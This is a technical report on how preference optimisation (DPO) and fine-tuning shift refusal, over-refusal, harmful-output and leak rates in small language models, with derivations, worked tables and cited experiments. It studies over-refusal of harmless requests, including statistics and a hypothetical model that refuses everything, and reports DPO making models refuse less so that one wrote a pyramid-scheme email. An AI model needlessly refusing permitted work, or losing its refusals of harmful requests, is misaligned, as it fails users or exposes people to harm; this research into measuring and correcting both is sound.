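# Trade-offs between refusal, harmful output and information leakage when small language models are trained with preference optimisation

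## Refusal, over-refusal, harmful output and leakage defined

A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Language models have grown from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). A small language model has up to about 4 billion, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. This cutoff is a convention, and Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, calls models with 7 to 9 billion parameters small. According to Dahir, people run such models through local tools, build them into applications, or rent them cheaply for products aimed at markets such as Africa and its diaspora.

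Learning to predict text does not teach a model to refuse requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a 1.72-billion-parameter model that a Brazilian public laboratory trained from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese, a language that open models serve poorly. After general instruction training, the model refused only about 1 to 3% of harmful requests. A group in that position has to add refusals itself by training the model a little further, usually without a large company's hardware. This training is meant to reduce harmful answers, but it may also make the model refuse harmless questions, produce replies that make no sense, or become more or less likely to reveal information it should withhold. Whether one of these can improve without another getting worse depends on how each is defined and counted.

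The simplest kind of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example answers, which can include refusals, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives each answer a higher probability. Menezes and colleagues adjusted all of their model's weights this way on 291,223 examples, then added refusals with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains fewer parameters. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W frozen, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their scaled product to W. A square matrix in a model of that width (2,048) holds about 4.2 million numbers, while B and A at the group's chosen rank of 32 together hold about 131,000, or 3%. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, used a lower rank of 8 in four layers of a 270-million-parameter model. For a 2-billion-parameter model,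 they also stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, a combination known as QLoRA.

SFT shows the model only answers to imitate. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If a user asks for help emptying a stranger's bank account, the chosen answer declines and the rejected answer explains how. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the chosen answer gives the command and the rejected answer declines. In a privacy pair, a user might ask for another customer's account number; the chosen answer withholds it and the rejected answer reveals it. Yang and colleagues built their privacy pairs this way, using artificial identifiers.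 The model must learn from the prompt when to refuse, because refusals are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others.

### The rates and their denominators

Each rate is a fraction with its own set of prompts underneath.

| Rate | Counted over | Replies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests | Refusals |
| Harmful output rate | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
| Evasive rate | Harmful requests | Irrelevant or senseless replies, neither refusals nor harmful |
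| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests | Refusals |
| Disclosure leak rate | Requests from someone not entitled to a fact that the model holds | Replies that reveal the fact |
| Extraction rate, for training-data leaks | Secrets in the training data | Secrets that the model reproduces |

Researchers usually call the harmful output rate the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial, meaning worded to get around the model's training.

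The top three rows share a denominator. If every reply to a harmful request gets exactly one of the three labels, then

refusal rate + harmful output rate + evasive rate = 1.

So harmful output can fall by ten percentage points because the model refuses ten more requests in every hundred, or because it gives incoherent replies to ten more. It can fall even when the model refuses far less often. Dahir gave four models the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali, and had a larger model label each reply as refused, complied or unclear. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters (above the small range), refused 83 of the English prompts and complied with 17. In Somali it refused 5, complied with 4 and gave unclear replies to the other 91. Its harmful output rate fell from 17% to 4% because it could barely write Somali, which is not one of its supported languages. Anyone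 who saw only that rate would mistake the drop for a safety improvement.

Evasive replies also occur in fluent models. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) includes a case in which the model repeats the harmful prompt without declining or adding any substance. The share of non-refusals that are harmful can also vary a great deal within one model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used a classifier that judges refusal and harm separately. It labelled 62% of the non-refusing replies to unsafe prompts as harmful, and 89% when the reply had to open with the word "How". Both figures are on the high side because the harmful label included replies that only began to comply or repeated the request. Subtracting the refusal rate from one is therefore a poor estimate of harmful output.

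The three labels need rules for borderline cases. A model may announce a refusal and then supply the instructions anyway. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a response by what it does, regardless of what it claims to do, and Dahir likewise counts a disclaimer followed by substantive instructions as compliance. A reply that turns a dangerous question into a safe one and answers that is harder to classify. Li and colleagues found some form of this substitution in 39% of the refusals they collected from 16 models, most of them large. Both schemes still count this kind of reply as a refusal, since the user did not get what they asked for.

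*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) defines the categories differently. Its instructions to the judge count evasion as refusal and include a separate label for safe compliance. If a judge following them classed all 91 of Aya's unclear Somali replies as evasions, the refusal rate would be 96%, compared with Dahir's 5% for the same text. Two published refusal rates are comparable only if both studies treat evasive answers the same way. This matters particularly for small models because they produce more nonsense than large ones.

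### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The standard tests for over-refusal use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because almost no model refuses ordinary requests such as converting miles into kilometres.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a word with an innocent and a dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others use violent figures of speech, ask how to gut a fish, ask for the definition of a crime, or set the violence inside a video game. A further 200 prompts are clearly unsafe. The researchers made most of them by changing a safe prompt as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. Comparing a model's answers to the two sets shows whether it responds to the meaning or only to the vocabulary. Llama 2 with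 70 billion parameters, run with its original system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game, and partly refused the other.

Partial refusals, which first decline and then answer, also complicate this count. For example, a reply might warn against killing time at airports and then suggest ways to do it. The same Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals are counted, and a summary table may not show which.

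Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, generated test prompts automatically instead of writing them by hand. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five prompts meant to look harmful but be safe. Three larger models voted on every rewritten prompt, and those that a majority judged safe went into the test. It contains 80,000 such prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts as a control. A typical safe prompt asks about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, or about legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered. These are closer to being harmful than questions about Minecraft weapons, and a reader may hesitate over some of them. Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful.

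They also consider XSTest too easy for newer models, citing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which answers nearly all of it properly. XSTest may not be too easy for a 1-billion-parameter model after refusal training, because a model that small might lose the ability to read a word in context. The hard subset of OR-Bench has the opposite drawback, since its makers selected prompts that much larger models had failed on.

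Neither test measures the quality of the answer. Röttger and colleagues count every direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. This is reasonable for a model like GPT-4, but it can be very misleading for small models or models given tasks beyond their ability. When Dahir gave Llama-3.1-8B 50 harmless prompts in Somali, its over-refusal rate was zero, but it gave a helpful answer to only 2% of them.

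### Two kinds of leak

A disclosure leak occurs when a model reveals something from the conversation or its system prompt that it had instructions to protect. For example, an assistant in a care home may have read the sentence "Mr Costa now takes insulin at eight". Repeating this to the night nurse is part of its job, but repeating it to Mr Costa's employer is a leak. A classifier that looks for harmful content would correctly find nothing wrong with the sentence in either case. Leaks therefore have to be labelled separately from harmful output, because harm of the kind discussed above is mostly visible in the request and the reply, while a leak depends on who is asking and what they are entitled to know.

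The usual theory behind this is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises it as judging privacy by whether a flow of information fits the social norms of its context. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists five things that such a norm specifies: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared. In the care home, only the recipient changed. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses two yes-or-no questions, whether the context calls for the information and whether the recipient's role is legitimate. Sharing is right only if both answers are yes. A model that never shares anything is therefore right in three of the four combinations, and would score 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. In the fourth, it wrongly withholds information, which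 is the privacy counterpart of over-refusal, and a leak rate alone does not measure this.

Refusals also distort leak rates, because a model that declines every task leaks nothing. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) so reports both the leakage rate over all responses and an adjusted rate over only the responses that a judge found helpful. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, counts leaks only among runs in which the agent did not refuse. If training makes a model refuse more, the rate over all responses can fall while the adjusted rate stays the same, which means the model leaks as often as before on the tasks it still performs.

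A training-data leak occurs when a model's outputs or probabilities reveal information that its parameters hold from training, regardless of what anyone said in the conversation. One test plants canaries, which are artificial secret strings, in the training data and looks for them afterwards. The simplest measure is the share of canaries that the model can be made to reproduce. Yang and colleagues used a more sensitive one, the average log-probability that the model gives to the hidden end of a canary when it sees the beginning. They also used membership inference, which uses the model's probabilities to judge whether a given example was in its training data. This attack can work even if the model never outputs anything secret. A model could refuse to give out a telephone number in every conversation and still assign its digits a probability that reveals the number was in the training data,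 so success against disclosure leaks is no evidence about training-data leaks.

Both kinds of leakage overlap with harmful requests. Dahir's harmful prompts include a privacy category, with requests for doxxing (publishing a private person's details) and identity theft, so declining these raises the ordinary refusal rate. Refusing to give private details can also be over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues included safe questions such as what James Bond's social security number is. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of their safe prompts about the private details of fictional characters, compared with 6.4% of their safe prompts overall.

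### Three models on 300 prompts

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives three models 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones and 100 that involve confidential information. Each request in the last group asks for a protected fact and for a task that the model could do without revealing it. One model always refuses, one always complies, and the third falls between these two.

| Out of 100 | Always refuses | Always complies | In between |
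|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refused | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Harmful: harmful answer | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Harmful: evasive answer | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Harmless: refused | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Confidential: refused | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Confidential: work done, fact withheld | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Confidential: fact leaked | 0 | 100 | 20 |

The model that always refuses scores best on refusal rate, harmful output rate and leak rate, but worst on over-refusal rate, where the model that always complies scores best. The model in between is the only usable one of the three, yet it does not score best on any of the four rates. Röttger and colleagues make the same point about the extremes, which is why they added unsafe prompts to a test of over-refusal. The leak rate of the model in between also depends on the denominator. It is 20% over all the confidential prompts, but 40% over the 50 that the model did not refuse.

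If training broke a fourth model so badly that it answered everything with gibberish, the model would score zero on harmful output, over-refusal and disclosure leaks. Only its refusal rate or its answers would reveal the problem.

Adding the errors together does not settle the ranking either, because the sum needs weights that can't be derived from the test results. If a harmful answer or a leak is k times as bad as a needless refusal of a harmless request, and we ignore the work left undone on the confidential prompts, the model that always refuses has a total of 100 and the model in between has a total of 15 + 28k. The model that always refuses is useless, yet it has the lower total once k exceeds about 3. If harmless requests are ten times as common in real use as each of the other kinds, the break-even point rises to about 30.

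Real models show a similar spread between the extremes. Across 32 models, most of them much larger than the small models this report covers, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often models refused harmful prompts and how often they refused safe ones. One version of GPT-3.5 refused 57% of their hard safe prompts. A later version refused 13% of these, but only 62% of the harmful prompts.

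Results were less orderly for the small Portuguese models that Menezes and colleagues compared on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. Their own final model and Tucano2-qwen, a rival with 1.5 billion parameters, had the same over-refusal rate of 9.2%, but their model refused 97.2% of the harmful requests and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%. The lowest over-refusal rate, 5.4%, belonged to a model with 460 million parameters that refused only 3.2% of the harmful requests, and the difference from their own model's over-refusal rate was too small to be statistically reliable. Tucano-2b4, with 2.4 billion parameters, refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (21.2% against 14.7%).

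## How DPO shifts the chance of a refusal

DPO can make a small model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests, or fewer of both, and sometimes it improves one refusal rate without worsening the other. The results vary partly because the DPO loss covers only the training prompts. It falls when the model comes to favour refusals on the harmful prompts in that set, but it doesn't measure responses to other prompts, which will account for most of the refusals users see.

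### From reward to loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as human raters would. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, by maximising

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

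Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r(x, y) is the answer's reward, and E is the average over prompts and answers. π(y | x) is the probability of y given x under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers of the model in training. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. β is a positive number that sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

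If the model could take on any probabilities at all, the best ones would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, and the reward for refusing is higher by 1. The best model then refuses about 45% of the time with β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1.

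Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because a language model has far too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l to be σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. What remains is β times the margin m:

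m = log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

DPO makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ( β m )

DPO needs no reward model, and the language model does not have to generate answers during training. At the start, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so m = 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

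The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. RLHF penalises the model for moving away from the reference model on any answer it might write to a training prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this penalty as implicit in DPO, where the reference model enters the calculation only through the two recorded answers.

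### What one training step does

A training step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single pair, that direction is

β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The first term in the square brackets therefore pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up, and the second pushes that of the rejected answer down.

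The factor σ(−βm) is the probability of the wrong ordering of the two answers under the model's current margin m. It starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10 and to 0.007 at a margin of 50, but rises to 0.73 at a margin of −10, where the ordering is wrong. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

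DPO's push on a pair of answers depends on how badly the model ranks them relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer e^20 times the probability of the refusal. A margin of 10 means that training has cut this ratio by a factor of e^10, so the harmful answer is still e^10 times as probable, but the push has fallen by almost half. A good margin is therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour. In a DPO run by Menezes and colleagues, the model had nearly perfect training scores but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

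### What β, the learning rate and the number of epochs control

In the derivation, β determines how far the best model lies from the reference model. It has this effect if raters sometimes disagree. If 73% of them prefer the refusal, the loss is lowest at βm = 1, so the margin m is 10 when β = 0.1 and 2 when β = 0.5.

Safety pairs rarely contain such disagreement about which response is better. Developers mark the refusal as better for every harmful request, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. β then no longer sets a stopping point, but it determines how soon the push towards refusal fades. A pair's weight in the gradient drops to 1% at a margin of about 46 with β = 0.1, and at about 9 with β = 0.5. A smaller β therefore usually lets the model drift further in the same amount of training. It also shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, but common optimisers such as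 Adam largely cancel this by rescaling gradients by their recent size.

How much DPO changes the model also depends on the learning rate, which scales each step, and on the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Learning rates for DPO are very low. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, which is 40 times lower. Their preference pairs ranked answers by general helpfulness, and this DPO stage reduced the models' refusal rate on harmful requests by 24 to 32 percentage points. The reduction was smaller when they lowered the DPO learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷. A lower learning rate limits unwanted changes, though it presumably limits the wanted ones as well.

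### Why a pair about one request changes the answers to others

A language model has no separate parameters for each prompt, so a step that makes it refuse prompt x also alters its answer to another prompt x′. For small steps, the change in the log-probability of refusing x′ is roughly

learning rate × ∇ log π(refusal | x′) · (direction of the step on x)

where the dot multiplies the two directions entry by entry and adds up the results. If the answers to x and x′ depend on the parameters in similar ways, the product is large and positive, and the refusal spreads. If they depend on unrelated parameters, it is close to zero. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis from SFT to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that take images as well as text, writes the DPO step as one contribution from the chosen answer minus one from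 the rejected answer. The algebra carries over, but only experiments can show how similar the gradients of two prompts are.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this for SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. They then compared gradients for 25 toxic prompts, 25 that only looked toxic, and 25 ordinary ones. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the first piece of text in each reply, which largely decides whether a refusal follows. The gradients for toxic and toxic-looking prompts were very similar throughout training, so the models did not learn to treat the two groups differently, and refusals of both rose together. The 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually refused more than 75% of toxic prompts and more than 20% of toxic-looking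 ones. Early in training, it also gave refusals a probability of about 10% when asked to describe how a hurricane forms, although that is a single prompt.

With training pairs about harmful requests, the model can lower the loss in two ways. It can become more likely to refuse any request, or it can learn which requests are harmful and become more likely to refuse those. If the chosen answer in every pair is a refusal, both changes raise every margin, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Adding harmless prompts with a refusal as the rejected answer changes this, because a general increase in refusal then raises the margin on the harmful pairs and lowers it on the harmless ones. With equal numbers of both, starting from m = 0, a uniform shift towards or away from refusal increases the total loss, so the model has to treat the two groups differently to reduce it. It may still separate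 them by something other than harmfulness, such as writing style if the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections.

The similarity of the gradients and the joint rise in refusals were both measured during SFT. The algebra makes it plausible that the same similarity drives over-refusal under DPO, but this is an inference. The claim that small models in particular learn to refuse more often in general, because they lack the capacity to tell prompts apart, is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it.

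In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless Arabic prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, a random harmful prompt scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one 94% of the time, compared with 95.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Refusing whenever the score passed a calibrated threshold would have given the 3-billion-parameter model a refusal rate of 86.8% and an over-refusal rate of 14.0%. Both rates are slightly better than the model achieved after SFT and DPO, so the training made poor use of the information in its activations.

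### Moving the threshold or separating the prompts

The two routes are easiest to compare in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model refuses. A greater general readiness to refuse adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusal for every prompt. Better separation raises the log-odds for harmful prompts and leaves them unchanged or lowers them for other prompts. The table applies both changes to three hypothetical groups of prompts.

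| Prompts | Refused before | +1 everywhere | +2 everywhere | +1 on harmful, −1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Borderline (harmless but alarming) | 30% | 54% | 76% | 14% |
| Plainly harmless | 2% | 5% | 13% | 1% |

Adding 1 everywhere raises refusal of harmful requests by 6 points and over-refusal of borderline prompts by 24. Adding a second unit raises refusal by only 2 or 3 more points and over-refusal by another 22. The table shows a small increase in refusals of plain prompts, but these prompts make up most of what people ask. If they are 100 times as common as harmful requests, the first unit causes over 300 needless refusals for every 6 harmful requests it stops.

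A DPO result in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fits this pattern closely. With β = 0.1, safe responses to one set of risky prompts rose from 85.95% to 94.22%, and over-refusal on XSTest rose from about 8% to 19%. Both are increases of almost exactly 1 in log-odds. On a second set of risky prompts, where the model was already 96% safe, the gain was only 0.3 in log-odds. With other ways of choosing the preference pairs, the model reached 100% safety but refused 48% of the XSTest questions.

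Zbib and colleagues applied DPO to four models that had already been trained using SFT with refusals. They trained for one epoch with β = 0.1, using 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts, with the refusal chosen, and 10,000 pairs for harmless prompts, with the refusal rejected. Only Qwen2.5-3B is small; the others have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column is calculated from their rates.

| Model | Harmless / harmful refused after SFT | After DPO | Change in log-odds |
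|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | −0.29 / −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | −0.36 / −0.36 |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | −0.01 / −0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | +0.48 / +0.67 |

The change in Qwen2.5-7B was almost purely a shift of threshold towards answering. Llama moved towards refusing on the same data. Its refusals rose slightly more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but the difference is about the size of the sampling error. The small model lost more refusals on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, which is worse than a shift of threshold alone. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of pair did not prevent these changes, and the experiment does not explain why the models moved in opposite directions. The DPO figures come from a single random seed, and in a check of 300 responses the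 automatic judge agreed with the final human labels 88.7% of the time. Log-odds of a group's average rate are also only a rough guide, because the prompts within a group differ.

DPO appears to have done better in Hausa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), adding DPO after SFT cut over-refusal to 11%, close to the original model's level, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. This looks like better separation, but a small drop in refusals of harmful prompts could go undetected when the measured rate is 100%. If the true rate were 99.9%, subtracting 1 from the log-odds would lower it to 99.7%, a change that a test of ordinary size could easily miss. The Hausa also got worse, and 94 to 95% of the refusals after DPO were of low quality. The DPO loss compares two answers but does not measure how well either is written.

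Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's experiments show both a lower threshold for refusing and better separation of harmful from harmless prompts. They gave two copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model identical SFT and DPO, but one copy's pretraining had ended with safety-related text and the other's with web pages. The safety copy's refusal rate fell 11 points less than the web copy's on the harmful prompts of OR-Bench and 13.5 points less on its hard harmless prompts, which suggests a lower threshold for refusing. When they repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, the safety copy refused 69% of harmful requests after DPO and the web copy 59%, yet both refused about 38% of the hard harmless prompts. The same intervention improved separation in this model, though the two Pythia copies had started from somewhat different refusal rates.

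Lu, Xu and colleagues tried to create this separation deliberately by adding a stage before the refusal training. They used 250 harmless but toxic-looking prompts and 500 toxic ones to train the model to push its internal representations of the two groups apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stayed frozen. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that this limits how similar the two groups' gradients can be, so refusals learned on one group should spread less to the other. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety, in Qwen2.5-1.5B as well as the larger models. One of their five over-refusal tests, XSTest, also supplied all 250 toxic-looking training prompts, so the other four are better evidence. The refusal training was again SFT, and it is unclear whether the extra stage would help DPO as much.

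### Training length and β in experiments

The clearest step-by-step record comes from an SFT run in which Zbib and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen2.5-3B on refusals alone. Before training, the model refused 9.5% of harmless prompts and 71.0% of harmful ones. After 15 steps of 32 examples each, it refused 23.4% and 90.1%, close to a rise of 1 in log-odds for both. Between steps 20 and 30, refusals of harmful prompts had little room to rise and went from 95.7% to 100%, while refusals of harmless prompts went from 37.8% to 82.8%.

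When the training data also included helpful answers, longer training did not always increase refusals. On a mix with 30% refusals, Qwen2.5-3B's over-refusal rate rose from 24.6% after 50 steps to 35.6% after 313. ALLaM's fell from 39.9% after 50 steps to 19.5% after 200, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 98.2% to 92.4%. The direction of the change therefore depends on the data and the model's starting point, and longer training makes the change larger.

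In studies of larger models and other training methods, longer training did not remove the trade-off. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned from its own answers for up to 12 epochs. More training could reduce over-refusal and increase harmful compliance, and the paper recommends using both rates to choose when to stop. Over-refusal on XSTest could also differ by 8 points between two runs that differed only in their random seed, so small differences between epochs may be due to chance. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), extending SFT to six epochs did not improve the balance between safety and refusal.

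*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) varied the number of safety pairs used in DPO training. Over-refusal stayed fairly stable in most models, but it rose above 20% in Llama-3.1-70B with close to 4,000 pairs. That model was one of the largest tested, so the result does not fit the idea that over-refusal is mainly a problem of small models. Over-refusal stayed stable in a Qwen model of about the same size.

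*slm-125m-dpo*, a model card by prajwal55 on the sharing site Hugging Face, gives one small example of the effects of both training length and β. It describes a 125-million-parameter model for legal and financial questions, trained with DPO on 1,210 preference examples. The card reports "abstention", which here means declining a question that the supplied passage does not answer. The questions are not harmful, so abstention is only analogous to a safety refusal.

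After one epoch with β = 0.1, the model declined 60.3% of unanswerable questions and 26.3% of answerable ones. A second epoch raised these rates by 5.8 and 8.4 percentage points. These are the developer prajwal55's own measurements, and with 121 unanswerable questions in the test, 5.8 points is only seven questions. The second epoch did increase correct refusals, so the model card's claim that the first "strictly dominates" it is too strong. The second epoch is still a poor trade-off, and prajwal55 does not consider either version usable.

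With β = 0.3 or 0.5, the same model never abstained. The card concludes that abstention begins only once the model's KL divergence from its starting point passes a threshold. But the runs with no abstention had a KL of 0.06 or less, and the next run measured had 0.32, so abstention could have begun anywhere in between, suddenly or gradually.

β had a much smaller effect in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), where lowering it from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the number of confident false answers to 22,267 questions from 1,595 to 1,701, or by about 7%. Neither comparison measured refusals of harmful requests, so a developer who wants to know how β affects refusal and over-refusal in a small model would have to vary β and count both.

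## When training on refusals lowers them or changes nothing

Likelihood displacement can make a refusal less likely even when the refusal is the chosen answer. Suppose β = 0.1 and the model's probabilities for one harmful request change as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen refusal | −20 | −22 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −25 | −60 |
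| Margin m | 0 | 33 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The refusal's log-probability has fallen by 2, which makes the refusal about seven times less likely than before (e² ≈ 7.4). The rejected answer's log-probability has fallen by 35, so m = −2 + 35 = 33, and the loss, −log σ(3.3), is about 0.04. A developer who watched only the loss would think training had gone well.

The probabilities of all replies add up to 1, so if both recorded answers become less likely, other replies must become more likely. This pair loses only about two billionths, because any exact wording of a refusal is improbable. But the same training changes the probabilities of many other replies, including refusals with different wording. If the lost probability goes to other refusals, users will notice no difference. If it goes to harmful answers, the refusal training has made the model less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*,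 Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign when the replies that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic displacement by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT, they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over runs with different prompts. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.4.

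They explain this by how a model chooses a word. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and stores another list of the same length for each word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies h by that word's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A higher score means a higher probability. When the answers are single words, DPO moves h in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Every word whose list points in that direction gets a higher score, whether or not it appears in the pair.

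In an invented example with only two numbers per word, the first could stand for agreement and the second for how mild the word is. "No" minus "Never" is then (1, 2), and moving h by that amount has these effects:

| Word | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +4 | 10% | 87% |

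The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but it usually answers "Yes". "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it also moves the model towards agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of what they have in common, and the remainder may have little to do with "No". In Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. The invented example leaves out how training changes the words' own lists.

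The rise of "Yes" was brief. By step 25 of the OLMo-1B runs, nearly all the probability had moved to other spellings of "no", which is benign. When the researchers skipped the SFT round, "Yes" was not among the answers that gained the most probability in OLMo-1B. In Gemma-2B, however, "Yes" rose sharply mostly when there had been no SFT. The experiment therefore shows that probability can move to an opposite answer, but not that it usually stays there.

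It also counts against one of the earlier explanations, that displacement comes from a small model's limited capacity. Learning a one-word answer to one prompt takes very little capacity, and the largest model tested, Llama-3-8B, had the largest drop. When it learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of its usual "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, though most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

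### Models that refused less

Razin and colleagues started with two models that already declined most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt in a set taken from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the replies, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both replies were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. They then trained the models for one epoch using DPO with β = 0.1.

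On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The training included nothing meant to keep the models helpful, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the drop.

A better explanation is that, for over 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals. For example, one prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen and rejected replies both declined to write it, in slightly different words. After DPO, the model wrote the email. DPO had trained the model against the rejected reply, which shared most of what made the chosen reply a refusal.

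Some of the remaining pairs contained two non-refusals, so their chosen answer also failed to refuse. The refusal rate fell even without these pairs. When the researchers trained the models on each type separately, pairs of refusals alone lowered the rate about as much as the full data did.

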